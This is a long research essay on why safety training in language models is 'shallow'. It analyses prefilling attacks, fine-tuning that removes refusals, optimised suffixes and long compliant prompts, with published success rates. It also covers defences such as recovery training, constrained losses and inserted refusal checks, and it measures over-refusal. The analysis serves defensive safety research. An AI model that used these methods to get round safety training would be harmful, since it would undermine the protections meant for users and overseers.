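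They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. After a full run on the harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the penalty. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Protecting five positions preserved most of the refusals, so much of the refusal behaviour in these two models depends on the opening tokens. The penalty slightly lowered Llama's score on one harmless task, writing database queries (from 99.1 to 98.5), and lowered its score on school mathematics somewhat more (from 41.7 to 37.4).

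### Which tokens change rank?

An earlier, simpler comparison covers ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. They then looked up how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the same preceding text.

On average, 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues call the other 7.8% "shifted". These were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Here", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", while factual content was usually unshifted. The share of shifted tokens was low in all three pairs of 7B models they examined. The differences also shrank as the response went on, and after about five tokens the aligned model's choice was usually among the base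 model's top five.

This is limited evidence about safety, because a token's probability can change a lot without its rank changing much. In the running example, a refusal opening with a 10% chance could easily be the base model's second choice, so it would not count as shifted even though training moved the log-odds by 10 nats. Most of the 1,000 instructions were also ordinary, so part of the early difference comes from training a model to open like a helpful assistant.

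The meaning of close agreement between the base and aligned models at later positions also depends on the text they read. Lin and colleagues used the aligned model's own answers, so agreement there shows that a base model can continue a reply, or a refusal, that the aligned model began. Agreement is a safety problem only on the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used, where it means that the aligned model would continue an answer it should have refused to start.

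Rank comparisons from 2026 give similar numbers for training in mathematics and reasoning. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), 78.9% of positions in the more heavily altered model were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, and reinforcement learning changed the base model's predictions less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined only positions where reinforcement learning had clearly changed the prediction. Even at those positions, the tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with one training method and more than 90% with another. Such training mostly promotes tokens that were already likely, although neither comparison involved refusals.

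### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

This pattern holds less well for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison on mathematics and science problems. Between an ordinary chat model and its base, disagreement about the top token became less common later in the response, as Lin and colleagues had found. Between a 32B reasoning model and a small non-reasoning model, it fell to about 20% of positions, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a small reasoning model from the same family stayed close to the large one throughout. The disagreements clustered at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps".

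Safety training that works through reasoning also affects tokens deeper into the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that divergence from the base model is high and sustained on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The trained model's divergence from the untrained version was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that stated the decision, and then faded. In this model, the peak was near the decision instead of at the start of the response, which suggests that the first token matters so much in an ordinary chat model because the decision usually falls there.

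An early peak can appear even without further training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had the same weights but also received a safety instruction. They measured the divergence between the two along 500 of the model's own responses to harmful requests. It peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about 30. It was especially large on words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", even after allowing for their position. The safety instruction therefore had less effect once the model had begun to comply.

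Outsiders can't compute these divergences for the largest commercial models, because they have neither the weights nor the base model. They can only examine the text of the refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, and only about 3% delayed the refusal with an explanation or other lead-in. The 3% figure is rough, because the AI judge agreed only moderately with human labels on whether a refusal was delayed.

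The wording of refusals has changed a great deal, however. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. The newer models still tend to refuse at the start of a response, but their ordinary refusals don't show how they would behave after a compliant opening.

### Training rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer

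The most straightforward explanation is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning naturally refuse at once, rather than writing half of a harmful answer first. The training therefore sets no target for a response that is already three sentences into harmful instructions.

RLHF could in principle fill this gap, but once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after starting one.

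A harmful answer can have a low overall probability only because its first token is unlikely. Qi and colleagues note that a model could reduce the first token's probability to zero and leave every later token's at 1. The model would never start the answer itself, but it would be certain to finish it if something else supplied the first token.

DPO is a partial exception. Its rejected responses can be complete harmful answers, so training also covers the later positions. But the preferred response is usually a refusal from the first word, so the pair contains no example of a refusal that begins partway through a harmful answer.

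### Later refusal tokens teach the model little

Even a long refusal in the training data may mainly train the model to produce the refusal's opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tendency of language models to continue a text in the direction it has taken. If the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started, the later tokens are predictable and so produce small gradients.

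Their argument uses the softmax Jacobian, a table of how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and pᵢ for its probability, the entries are:

Aᵢⱼ = ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise

The overall size of the table, written ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The eigenvalues of A all lie between 0 and 1. The sum of their squares, which equals ‖A‖², therefore can't exceed their plain sum, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries:

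‖A‖² ≤ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, the sum of squares is above (1 − ε)², so ‖A‖² is below 2ε. By the chain rule, the effect of the weights on the prediction is A multiplied by their effect on the logits. If the effect on the logits never exceeds some constant C, the effect on the prediction is below C√(2ε).

When ε is 1%, √(2ε) is about 0.14. As ε approaches zero, the gradient from that position vanishes. Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO, showing that later predictions stay near the base model's if the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps. The theorem describes how far a limited amount of training can move the model, but not where unlimited training would end up.

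The assumption is much stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, well short of 1. At 0.5, the bound on ‖A‖ is 0.87. Since ‖A‖ can't exceed 1 for any distribution, the inequality rules out almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption.

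The soft version may still be enough, because much of the remaining uncertainty is about wording. After "I cannot", a model may split its probability between "help" and "assist" while giving refusal as a whole a probability close to 1. We can roughly estimate the probability of refusal from the refusal-opening experiment. If we treat refusing as a single choice and count every harmless response as a refusal, the push towards refusing is proportional to the remaining chance of a harmful response. For the Llama-2-7B base model, that chance is about 0.69 without a fixed opening and 0.02 after "I apologize, but I cannot", so the push is 33 times smaller after that opening.

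This explains why the later part of a refusal contributes little. The lack of training examples is the more important cause of the model's behavior in the middle of a harmful answer, because the size of the gradient matters only where training supplies one.

### Do gradients fade along the response?

Bach and colleagues propose a more general cause, which would apply to any training in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. They give two mechanisms. First, early tokens depend on shorter chains of computation, so their gradients reach the weights at full strength, while attention over a longer context dilutes the gradients of later tokens. Second, early tokens are context for every later prediction, so weights that affect early positions receive gradients from many more terms of the loss than weights that affect late positions. On this account, safety training starts to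 transform the whole response but doesn't finish transforming the later part.

They define a gradient magnitude for each position but argue only in words that it declines at later positions, and the argument has weaknesses. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so late tokens have no separate weights that training could leave unchanged. Attention also connects any two positions directly, so the path between them doesn't grow with distance as it did in older recurrent networks.

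The theory also predicts too much, because nothing in it is specific to refusals. It implies that the effects of other kinds of fine-tuning should fade later in the response too, but reasoning models differ from non-reasoning models far into their responses. Fu and colleagues found an early peak without changing any weights, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from the way earlier words in a text narrow what can follow.

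Bach and colleagues treat "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as evidence of unfinished learning. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The most frequent were line breaks, brackets and an end-of-text marker, with few explicitly harmful words.

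These counts are hard to interpret. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so some tokens must be base-favored wherever the two models differ. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the model generation.

In a more informative experiment, they lowered the logits of base-favored tokens further during generation, in proportion to how much training had already lowered them. Exaggerating the existing offset this way made the model far more resistant to harmful openings. The offset at later positions may therefore point in the right direction but be too small.

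### The ideal solution is not shallow

Gu and colleagues list three causes of shallow alignment: people's habit of refusing first, the influence of early tokens on later ones, and the KL penalty. The KL penalty is a doubtful cause. It is part of the RLHF objective, yet the formula for the ideal solution to that objective shows that the solution is not shallow.

In the running example, a refusal earns a reward of 0, a harmful answer earns −2, and β is 0.2. The base model opens compliantly 90% of the time. Suppose now that 1% of its continuations after a compliant opening turn into refusals before they give anything harmful away, and that the reward model scores these like any other refusal. Applying the formula to each kind of response gives:

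| Response | Base probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses from the start | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 | 91.7% |
| Opens compliantly, then refuses | 0.009 | 1 | 0.009 | 8.25% |
| Opens compliantly and is harmful | 0.891 | 0.0000454 | 0.00004 | 0.04% |

The ideal model opens compliantly about 8% of the time, but it then refuses in more than 99.5% of those cases, so it is harmful only about 0.04% of the time. The compliant openings remain because a response that starts with "Sure" and then declines gets the same reward as any other refusal, and responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio.

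The depth of the solution hardly depends on the base model's 1% rate of turning back after a compliant opening. If that rate were 1 in 1,000, the ideal model would still turn back after 96% of its compliant openings, and at 1 in 10,000 it would do so after 69%. The share drops to half only when the base rate is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045%. The result also holds if the reward model penalizes turning back. If turning back earned −1 instead of 0, the ideal model would open compliantly only 0.1% of the time, but it would refuse afterwards in 60% of those cases.

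On a harmful answer, a model like this would diverge more from the base model at the later point where the response can turn back than at the opening. In the 1% example, the divergence is 4.6 nats at the later point and 1.8 nats at the opening. The real models that Qi and colleagues measured diverge a lot at the opening and little after it, which suggests that their training stopped well short of the ideal solution.

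Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that shallow alignment is optimal under standard objectives. The argument begins with the expected harm of an unfinished response, averaged over the ways the model might complete it. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm splits into one part for each position:

gradient from position t = average of Cov( expected harm after token t, gradient of ln π(token t) )

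The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the choice of token is associated with more or less harm. If the first k tokens fully determine whether the response is harmful, later tokens can't change the expected harm, so the covariance at every later position is zero. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. Training then doesn't push the model to change anything beyond it.

The proof is sound, but it applies only when harm is completely determined by that point. In the running example, this would mean the base model never turns back after a compliant opening. The ideal model would then leave everything after the opening unchanged. If the base model has even a small chance of turning back, the horizon and part of the gradient move to the later position.

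Young also shows that, without a sharp horizon, the divergence at each position is roughly limited by how much that position affects harm. This approximation holds only when λ, the weight on avoiding harm, is small relative to the KL penalty. In the running example λ is 10, which is far too large for the approximation to be reliable.

Young's formula still helps explain why training does not reach the deep solution. Suppose the opening and the later turning point each have their own logit. At the start of training, the gradient of expected harm is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.089 for the opening and 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0089 for the turning point, a tenth as large. Training therefore mostly changes the opening, which increases the imbalance. Once compliant openings have fallen to 1%, the gradient for the opening is about 100 times the gradient for the turning point.

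Changing more than the opening also gains little. The KL penalty plus the reward lost through harmful answers comes to 0.460 for the best model that changes only its opening, and 0.443 for the ideal model. RLHF would have to find this small improvement by sampling. When compliant openings are down to 1%, only one response in 100 gives the model a chance to start complying and then refuse. If it still does so at the base model's rate, this happens in only one response in 10,000.

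## Does the training still hold once a response has begun differently?

In most of the models that researchers have tested, safety training loses much of its effect once a harmful answer has begun. Suppose an aligned model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 1,000 tries, and a harmful answer follows 90% of those openings. The overall chance of a harmful answer that begins this way is then 0.09%. If someone else supplies the "Sure", the chance is 90%. Supplying that word raises the log-odds of compliance by 9.2 nats, from −7.0 to +2.2, without changing the model. Researchers call this technique prefilling. They fix the first tokens of the response, and the model has to continue from them.

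### Supplying the opening

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first few tokens of harmful answers to their 330 test instructions, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results. None of the answers were harmful without prefilling, but 42.1% were with 5 tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens, and the next 35 raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by only about 0.6 nats.

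The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and these figures count only responses that scored 5, so they exclude watered-down continuations. The software also discarded the less likely tokens at each step (a "top-p" setting of 0.6), so it would always pick a refusing token that had a 70% chance. The rates are therefore closer to the share of requests on which the model is more likely to continue than to refuse, rather than its average probability of continuing.

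Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) prefilled a range of models with openings from much longer harmful answers. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, prefilling 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

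These results look worse than Llama-2's partly because the experimenters scored them by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so a harmless continuation without such a phrase still counted as a failure to refuse. Lyu and colleagues used a similar keyword test on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with some extra refusal training, and counted 75.3% of attacks as successful after 25 tokens. GPT-4 had judged 56.1% of the original model's continuations harmful after 20 tokens.

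### Prefilling in Anthropic's interface

Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that developers use prefilling to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and keep Claude in character during role-play.

Anthropic has withdrawn support for prefilled responses from newer Claude models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog entry for a framework for building AI agents, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, because a prefilled response can now produce an error.

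Anthropic gives no reason in that entry, so the change may have had little to do with safety. It prevents outsiders from setting how a response begins through the interface, so they can't repeat the prefilling test there on the newest Claude models. The models may still be just as likely to continue a compliant opening once it is in place. A prompt that gets a model to write that opening itself would still take advantage of this, and anyone running an open-weight model can still set the opening because they control the software that picks each token.

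Commercial services can also stop an answer after it has begun. Anthropic's billing rules distinguish refusals before any output from refusals "mid-stream", although a separate filter could cause the mid-stream ones.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues created the examples that ordinary safety data lacks, in which a refusal begins partway through a harmful answer. They assembled 256 triplets, each with a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained the model to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer:

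minimise α · E[ −ln π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −ln π(y′ | x′) ]

The first term makes a refusal more probable after a partial harmful answer of length k. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with the model's own earlier responses y′ to preserve its normal behaviour. The weight α was 0.2.

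Meta's alignment data is not public, so the experiment added this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column below treats the rates as probabilities.

| Test | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% | −3.2 |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% | −3.3 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% | −2.1 |
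| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% | −0.9 |
| Worst of many samples, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% | −2.3 |

An optimised suffix is a string that an automated search adds to a request to make a compliant opening more likely. Recovery training helped less against these suffixes, probably because the search ran against the retrained model and could adapt to it. The figures average the three most successful of ten searches, so they are close to a worst case.

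The retraining made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed.

How far the protection reaches depends on the length of the harmful openings in the training data. The experimenters varied the maximum length and measured the share of harmful answers after different amounts of prefilling:

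| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to recover only from the first five tokens of a harmful response was nearly as vulnerable to a 160-token harmful opening as a model with no such training. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens protected the model well beyond that length.

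Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only pushes the point of failure deeper into the response, which seems too harsh. In their own tests, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B still refused after 47% to 61% of 500-token harmful openings, depending on the benchmark, while the original refused after at most 1.3%. Their case is stronger for attacks that work through the prompt. One that rewrites requests in fluent language succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original.

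### Harmful text later in a refusal

A harmful passage can also redirect a response that has started with a refusal. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short stretch of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. More than 75% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B did not return to refusing. Longer passages generally made this more likely, but even ten tokens could be enough.

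This requires the same control over the response as prefilling, so it does not give an outsider a new method of attack. "Depth" is the number of harmful tokens at the start of a response from which a model can recover. This result suggests that depth does not fully describe the remedy, since a model can recover from many harmful opening tokens and still follow a harmful passage that appears elsewhere.

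Lyu and colleagues therefore trained on the worst case they could find for each request. They took 50 tokens of a harmful answer, tried them at 32 random positions in a refusal, and scored every position:

score = (average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer) − (average log-probability per token of the likeliest refusal opening)

The score is a per-token measure related to the log-odds of compliance, so a high value means the model is more likely to continue than to refuse. Training then raised the probability of the refusal starting at the highest-scoring position. As in the recovery experiment, the data also included harmless instructions.

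They compared the resulting model with two other versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained further on plain refusals and one trained on recovery examples that all began with 50 harmful tokens. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase.

| Extra training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 later in a refusal | 100 later in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
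| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Worst-case insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Measured in log-odds, recovery training transfers considerably to harmful text later in a refusal, although Lyu and colleagues say it transfers poorly. For 25-token passages, the training lowered the log-odds of a successful attack by 4.3 nats at the start of the response and by 2.7 nats later on, so more than half of the benefit carried over.

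Insertion training, like recovery training, works best on the kind of interruption it trained on. The model resisted 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal, but when the 100 tokens came at the start of the response, it continued the harmful answer about as often as the recovery-trained model did. One likely reason is that an earlier refusal stays in the context and makes a second one more probable, while a response that is harmful from its first word contains no earlier refusal. On Gemma 2, insertion training protected less well against harmful openings than recovery training did. After 25 harmful tokens, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time with insertion training and 7.1% with recovery training.

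Insertion training also helped against attacks that were not used in the training. On 200 HarmBench requests, it cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%. Lyu and colleagues give no figures for usefulness or over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so we don't know whether the training worsened either.

### Refusing at any depth

Zhang and colleagues repeatedly return the model to the position where its safety training works best, without retraining it. A special marker comes before each of a chat model's turns, and safety training has made refusals likely straight after it. At intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software adds this marker to a copy of the unfinished answer and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

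With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the checks raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate from 0–1.3% to 79–94%, depending on the benchmark. They raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate to above 95%.

So the tendency to refuse depends on the model being at the start of a turn. It returns when the software puts the model back there, even after a long harmful answer. The model then has more information than it had at first, because its context includes the harmful answer as well as the request.

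The model's internal activations support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations at an inserted marker, and it distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Activations at the last ordinary token of the answer were much less informative. Stopping the answer whenever the classifier flagged the conversation as harmful gave refusal rates of 99.7% or higher on Gemma after the same 500-token openings.

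*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also proposes a way to deepen protection, but through training. The method deletes the refusal direction at random during training and aims to build refusal into the model's internal representations at every stage of a response.

Methods like these may also stop harmless answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to cues in the training data. A model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals learns to refuse in response to features of those requests, including some that are harmless in themselves. Recovery examples could plausibly add similar cues in the middle of an answer, because the harmful passages they interrupt also contain ordinary wording.

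The inserted checks raised few false alarms in testing. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the version that looks for a written refusal raised a false alarm on 6.2% of prompts and the classifier on 0.4%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, neither had a false alarm rate above 2%. The total refusal rate on XSTest must be higher than these figures, because Gemma refused 14.0% of the prompts without any checks and a check cannot reverse a refusal.

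The effect of recovery training on over-refusal is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say the training increases it substantially, but on XSTest they list 12.8% for the recovery-trained Gemma and 14.0% for the original. They say they measured the 12.8% as an increase on top of the 14.0%, and it supports their claim only if they did.

The checks have practical limits too. Some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and people who run the model themselves can switch the checks off.

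### Further fine-tuning

A model can also lose its refusals through further training, even if nobody interferes with its responses. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first two steps added about 2.9 nats to the log-odds of compliance, the next two 2.4 and the last two 0.8.

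Training on harmless data can also raise the rate. Summaries of everyday dialogues raised it to 23.4%, and database queries raised it to 15.4%. School mathematics had little effect, with a rate of 3.3%.

Most of the damage came in the first ten steps, after which the rate was 22.1% for the summaries and 13.6% for the queries. Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the opening tokens. The chat model assigns a very high probability to starting a helpful reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples begin directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large updates to the model's predictions for the first few tokens, which may also disrupt the refusal openings.

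Gemma hardly changed on the summaries, going from 1.8% to 2.0%. This does not show that Gemma was more robust, because its learning rate was only a quarter of Llama's.

Recovery training makes ordinary refusals more durable. After training on the summaries, the recovery-trained Llama gave harmful answers only 2.1% of the time, although training on harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%. The ability to recover mid-answer may be more fragile. Zhang and colleagues trained a recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary instructions for 50 steps, and its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a model's ability to recover while its refusals at the start of a response survive.

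The classifier on the inserted marker kept working for much longer. After 1,000 steps of the same kind of training, it still caught more than 99% of these harmful openings. The activations still separated harmful text from harmless text, as they did in the model fine-tuned to stop refusing.

### Constraining the first five tokens

The penalty that Qi and colleagues used to protect the first five tokens replaces the usual loss for each token yₜ with:

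loss at position t = (2/βₜ) · ln( 1 + exp(βₜ · Δₜ) )

Δₜ = ln π_aligned(yₜ) − ln π(yₜ)

Here π_aligned is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2σ(βₜ · Δₜ)

The two models are identical at the start, so Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1. As training makes a token more probable than it is under the frozen copy, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight shrinks. A larger βₜ makes it shrink sooner. The experiment set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has gained 2 nats of log-probability, its weight is 0.54 at the first position, 0.04 at the next four, and 0.90 after that.

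The weight never reaches zero, so the constraint slows change at the opening without ruling it out. Later positions can learn almost normally.

Besides limiting the damage from harmful examples, this loss kept Llama's rate of harmful answers after training on the dialogue summaries at 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, however, and a separate test shows how much that contributed:

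| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, gradual start | Constraint only | Constraint and gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

For the summaries, the gradual start accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which fits the idea that a few oversized early updates cause the damage. The constraint by itself did almost nothing. Against harmful examples, the constraint accounted for most of the improvement, and the gradual start did not help by itself.

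It also matters which tokens are constrained. When Qi and colleagues applied the weak setting of 0.1 to every token, harmful examples still raised the rate to 86.2%. Applying the strong setting of 2 to every token kept the rate at 0.5%, but the model learned almost nothing from the mathematics data and scored 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when only the opening was strongly constrained.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use the constraint to preserve the models' refusals, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss instead.

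The constraint also does not protect the model's behaviour after a harmful opening. The later tokens of the harmful examples still train the model to continue those answers, and no example trains it to switch to a refusal. If someone prefilled the opening, the constrained model would probably comply at least as readily as before.

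## How does accumulating context push the probability back?

Someone who can't write the start of a response can still use the prompt to make a compliant start more likely. A long prompt that repeatedly shows an assistant complying raises the log-odds of compliance until they cross zero, the point where compliance becomes more likely than not. In most experiments, safety training changed how far the log-odds had to rise more than how fast they rose, but in one experiment it did slow the rise.

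### The prompt as evidence

Suppose that text comes from two sources. One produces conversations in which the assistant behaves well, and the other produces conversations in which it behaves badly. A model that predicts text from both gives the ill-behaved source a small weight, α, before it has read anything. A prompt s then changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

ln( weight of ill-behaved source / weight of well-behaved source ) = ln( α / (1 − α) ) + ln( P₋(s) / P₊(s) )

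P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities of the prompt under the ill-behaved and well-behaved sources, respectively. Training determines the first term on the right, and the prompt determines the second. If the ill-behaved source always complies with harmful requests and the well-behaved source always refuses them, the left side is the log-odds of compliance.

Korbak and colleagues interpreted the reward in RLHF as evidence against compliance. The prompt is evidence for compliance, and the two add in log-odds. In the running example, training left the log-odds at −7.8, so α is about 0.04%. A prompt would have to be about 2,450 times as probable under the ill-behaved source to bring the odds back to even. If each example in the prompt were ten times as probable under that source, four examples would be enough.

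*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses the same sum for prompts that can include images as well as text. In its simplest version, every harmful example adds the same number of nats. A second version subtracts a correction for redundancy because similar examples partly repeat the same evidence.

### How long does the prompt have to be?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and look at the average score of the model's next sentence. Under their assumptions, some prompt brings that average below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is:

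(1/β) · ( ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4 )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt |
| β | A lower limit on the average evidence per sentence, in nats, when the ill-behaved source writes the prompt |
| γ | A negative score that the ill-behaved source's average never exceeds, whatever the prompt |
| ε | How close to γ the model's average score has to come |

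Here, β is a bound on the KL divergence between the two sources' predictions for the next sentence, averaged over texts by the ill-behaved source. It is unrelated to the β that multiplies the KL penalty in RLHF.

The proof follows from the sum above. If the ill-behaved source writes n sentences, the log-ratio ln(P₋/P₊) averages more than nβ, so it must reach nβ for at least one text of that length. At the length in the formula, nβ equals ln(4/(αε)). The odds in favour of the ill-behaved source are then at least 4/ε, so the well-behaved source has a weight below ε/4. Since scores differ by at most 2, the well-behaved source can raise the average by no more than ε/2.

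In the running example, ln 1/α is 7.8. If β is 2 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 11.5/2, which rounds up to six sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the ill-behaved source another 2,450 times rarer would add only four sentences.

Three further theorems cover common ways of making a model safer. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the jailbreak prompt needs only (ln n)/β more sentences. If the developer adds a prompt that encourages good behaviour, the number of extra sentences needed is roughly proportional to that prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals also count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the user has to supply enough text to outweigh them.

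### The test on Llama 2

Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. For the ill-behaved source, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements that display the bad side of a behaviour, such as being disagreeable. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights. The unmodified chat model stood in for the well-behaved source.

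They then had the ill-behaved copy write prompts and measured the divergence between the two models' next-sentence predictions. The divergence stayed above about 20 nats, and they used that value as an estimate of β.

The main test fed the chat model longer and longer prompts from the copy. If the theory is right, the chat model should start to predict text as the copy does, and the divergence between them should fall in a nearly straight line before levelling off near zero. A line fitted to the first three sentences gave a value of about 3 for (1/β) · ln 1/α, the number of sentences needed to reach even odds. The chat model's behaviour did get worse after about three sentences. A standard prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

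The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Both measurements, as described, compare the fine-tuned copy with the unmodified chat model, yet the divergence stays near 20 nats in one and falls in the other. The layout of the prompts may explain this difference, but the difference still makes the chat model a poor stand-in for a source that is supposed to stay well-behaved. The copy had also learned the style of a particular dataset, so some of the evidence in each sentence probably came from style rather than behaviour. The tests covered disagreeableness and anti-immigration views, not compliance with harmful requests.

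Training may raise β as well as lower α. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained model, their estimate of β was one-fifth of the estimate for the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer while also making each sentence of bad text stronger evidence for it. The required prompt length depends on the ratio of ln 1/α to β. If β rose fivefold, training would have to cut α from 10% to about 0.001% to keep that length the same.

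### What the theorem assumes

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so treating the model as a mixture assumes almost nothing. The strong assumptions are that the ill-behaved source keeps producing bad behavior after every possible prompt, including one that asks it to stop, and that the two sources stay at least β apart however long the text gets. If their predictions grow more alike as the text continues, each sentence provides less evidence, and the required length may grow faster than log(1/α).

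A real network may not be divided this way. Refusing to help with fraud and refusing to help with weapons could depend on different features of the request. Evidence that an assistant will help with one would then be weaker evidence that it will help with the other.

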